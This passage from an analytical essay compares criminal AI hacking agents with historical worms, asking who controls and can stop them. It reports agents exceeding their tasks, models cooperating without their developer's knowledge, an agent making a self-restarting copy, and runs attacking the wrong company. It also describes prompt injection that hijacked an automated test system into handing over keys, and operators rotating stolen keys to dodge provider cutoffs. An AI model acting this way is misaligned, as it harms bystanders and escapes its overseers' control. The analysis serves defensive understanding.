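When criminals use agents, their control over an attack's effects also depends on how the agents interpret instructions. A criminal who orders an agent to take everything of value from a company may not have thought about the company's suppliers, or about a hospital that uses the same server. Opus 4.7's prompt neither told it to attack outside companies nor ruled them out. Malware authors have always had to worry about bugs, but vague instructions are easier to write by mistake and harder to find by testing.

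Small error rates add up over many actions. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 harms somebody the operator wanted to leave alone. An agent that took 100,000 actions would then cause about ten such accidents. If the errors were independent, its chance of causing none would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Morris's one-in-seven rule failed in much the same way.

### What changes for exclusive control and stopping

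Rivals can copy an AI agent more easily than most malware because much of its design is in written instructions that any reader can adapt. Symantec's researchers obtained such instructions just by running a decoy. Criminals may not need to steal them, because publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI provide much of the software that a hacking agent needs. Two of the groups that Anthropic investigated used such frameworks.

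Agents also bring back a weakness that the makers of Conficker, Mozi and Kimwolf had fixed by signing their orders. An agent has to read unsigned text from the machines it attacks, and if it mistakes that text for an instruction, whoever wrote it can influence what the agent does. One criminal group has already used this against an AI company by hiding instructions in material that the company's automated test system was reading, and the system handed over its keys. Criminals' own agents are probably vulnerable too. Clark reports that the agent in the June ransomware attack read text planted on its target and acted on it, and that this happened again in sessions weeks apart. Such text could let rivals take over an agent or let defenders stop it.

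Who can stop an AI agent depends mainly on where its model runs. If the model runs on a commercial service, the provider can cut off access, as Anthropic did in every operation it reported. The operator doesn't control this kill switch, much as WannaCry's operators didn't control the domain name that stopped it. Stolen keys make the cutoff less reliable, because the provider has to recognize the misuse first and the operator can then move to another key. The activist's software switched between stolen keys automatically, which also mixed the activist's requests with those of the keys' real owners.

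No provider can stop a model that runs on captured machines, so the machines' owners have to clean them one by one, as they did with Conficker. The operator may not be able to stop it either if he loses contact with the machines. An operator whose agent runs as a single program on his own server can switch it off, so he is better able to stop it than Morris was to stop his worm, if he notices the problem in time.

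### Objections

Criminals who want money need considerable control over their agents. A ransomware operator whose agent loses the decryption keys won't be paid for long, because victims learn that paying is useless, as they did with WannaCry. The market should therefore favour operators who keep their agents reliable, and the improved encryption in the second JadePuffer attack fits this. But the profit motive gives operators reason to prevent only the failures that reduce their income. Aisuru's operators, for example, tolerated the congestion they caused at internet providers, since it cost them little. The profit motive also leads operators to correct mistakes only after they have happened, and it does not restrain people with other motives. Halstead and Righetti expect that many people would release destructive worms if AI made it easy enough.

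A criminal who switches off every approval step and lets an agent run for days may not know what it will damage, but he knows it may damage something. Under the definition used for earlier cases, harm that he foresaw and accepted is not a loss of control. Some of the harm from criminals' agents will be of this kind, and it will be hard to distinguish from accidents.

A more serious objection is that most agents do not copy themselves. The worst losses of control in the past involved exponential growth, which left no time for corrections. No documented criminal agent has grown that way. An agent working alone does damage roughly in proportion to how long it runs, and the damage stops when someone ends the program, apart from any malware it has left behind. The history of worms is therefore a poor guide to how much harm today's agents can do, but it would become a much better one if criminals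 built agents that copy themselves, as researchers have done in laboratories.

Finally, unlike a worm with fixed code, an agent can sometimes recognize that its actions are not working, which could prevent some accidents like those in the historical cases. Every copy of WannaCry had the same fault and could not detect it. In the June ransomware attack, the agent diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. An agent in the position of Kaye's malware might have noticed that routers were crashing instead of joining the botnet and tried something else.

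But the same agent that fixed the login apparently did not notice that it had failed to save the encryption key. Agents seem to correct errors that block their next step much more reliably than errors that affect someone else or cause problems later. Separate runs can also make the same mistake, as copies of a worm do. All four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company. When agents' behaviour does vary between runs, a successful trial is weaker evidence that the next run will go well than it would be for a fixed program.

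Together, the objections weaken the argument but do not defeat it. The developers caused some harm they did not want, so criminals who give agents broad instructions and no outside limits probably will too. The evidence does not support predicting harm on the scale of WannaCry while the agents stay on a few machines.

### Going too far and having other aims

An AI agent could go too far while trying to do what its operator asked, or it could have aims of its own. In the second case, it would use the operator's machines for something he never wanted and might resist his attempts to stop it. Past malware is evidence only about the first case. The Morris worm and Conficker had no aims of their own, so they cannot help to estimate how likely an AI model is to develop aims that conflict with its operator's.

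The agents in the test incidents also went too far in pursuing the tasks they were given. Anthropic found that its models pursued only the assigned exercise, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task. OpenAI's models did work together without the company's knowledge, but apparently to do better on the test they had been given. Scientific American points out that agents can do damage without any agenda of their own.

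An outside observer may be unable to tell whether an agent is following its instructions or departing from them. A victim who saw only that the Toronto agent had set up a copy to restart itself might think it was trying to survive, but restarting also helped it spread, which was its task. The researchers could interpret this behavior because they had written the instructions and recorded every step. Criminal investigators would often have neither the instructions nor a full record, which is why nobody can yet say whether the agent in the June ransomware attack did what its operator told it to do.
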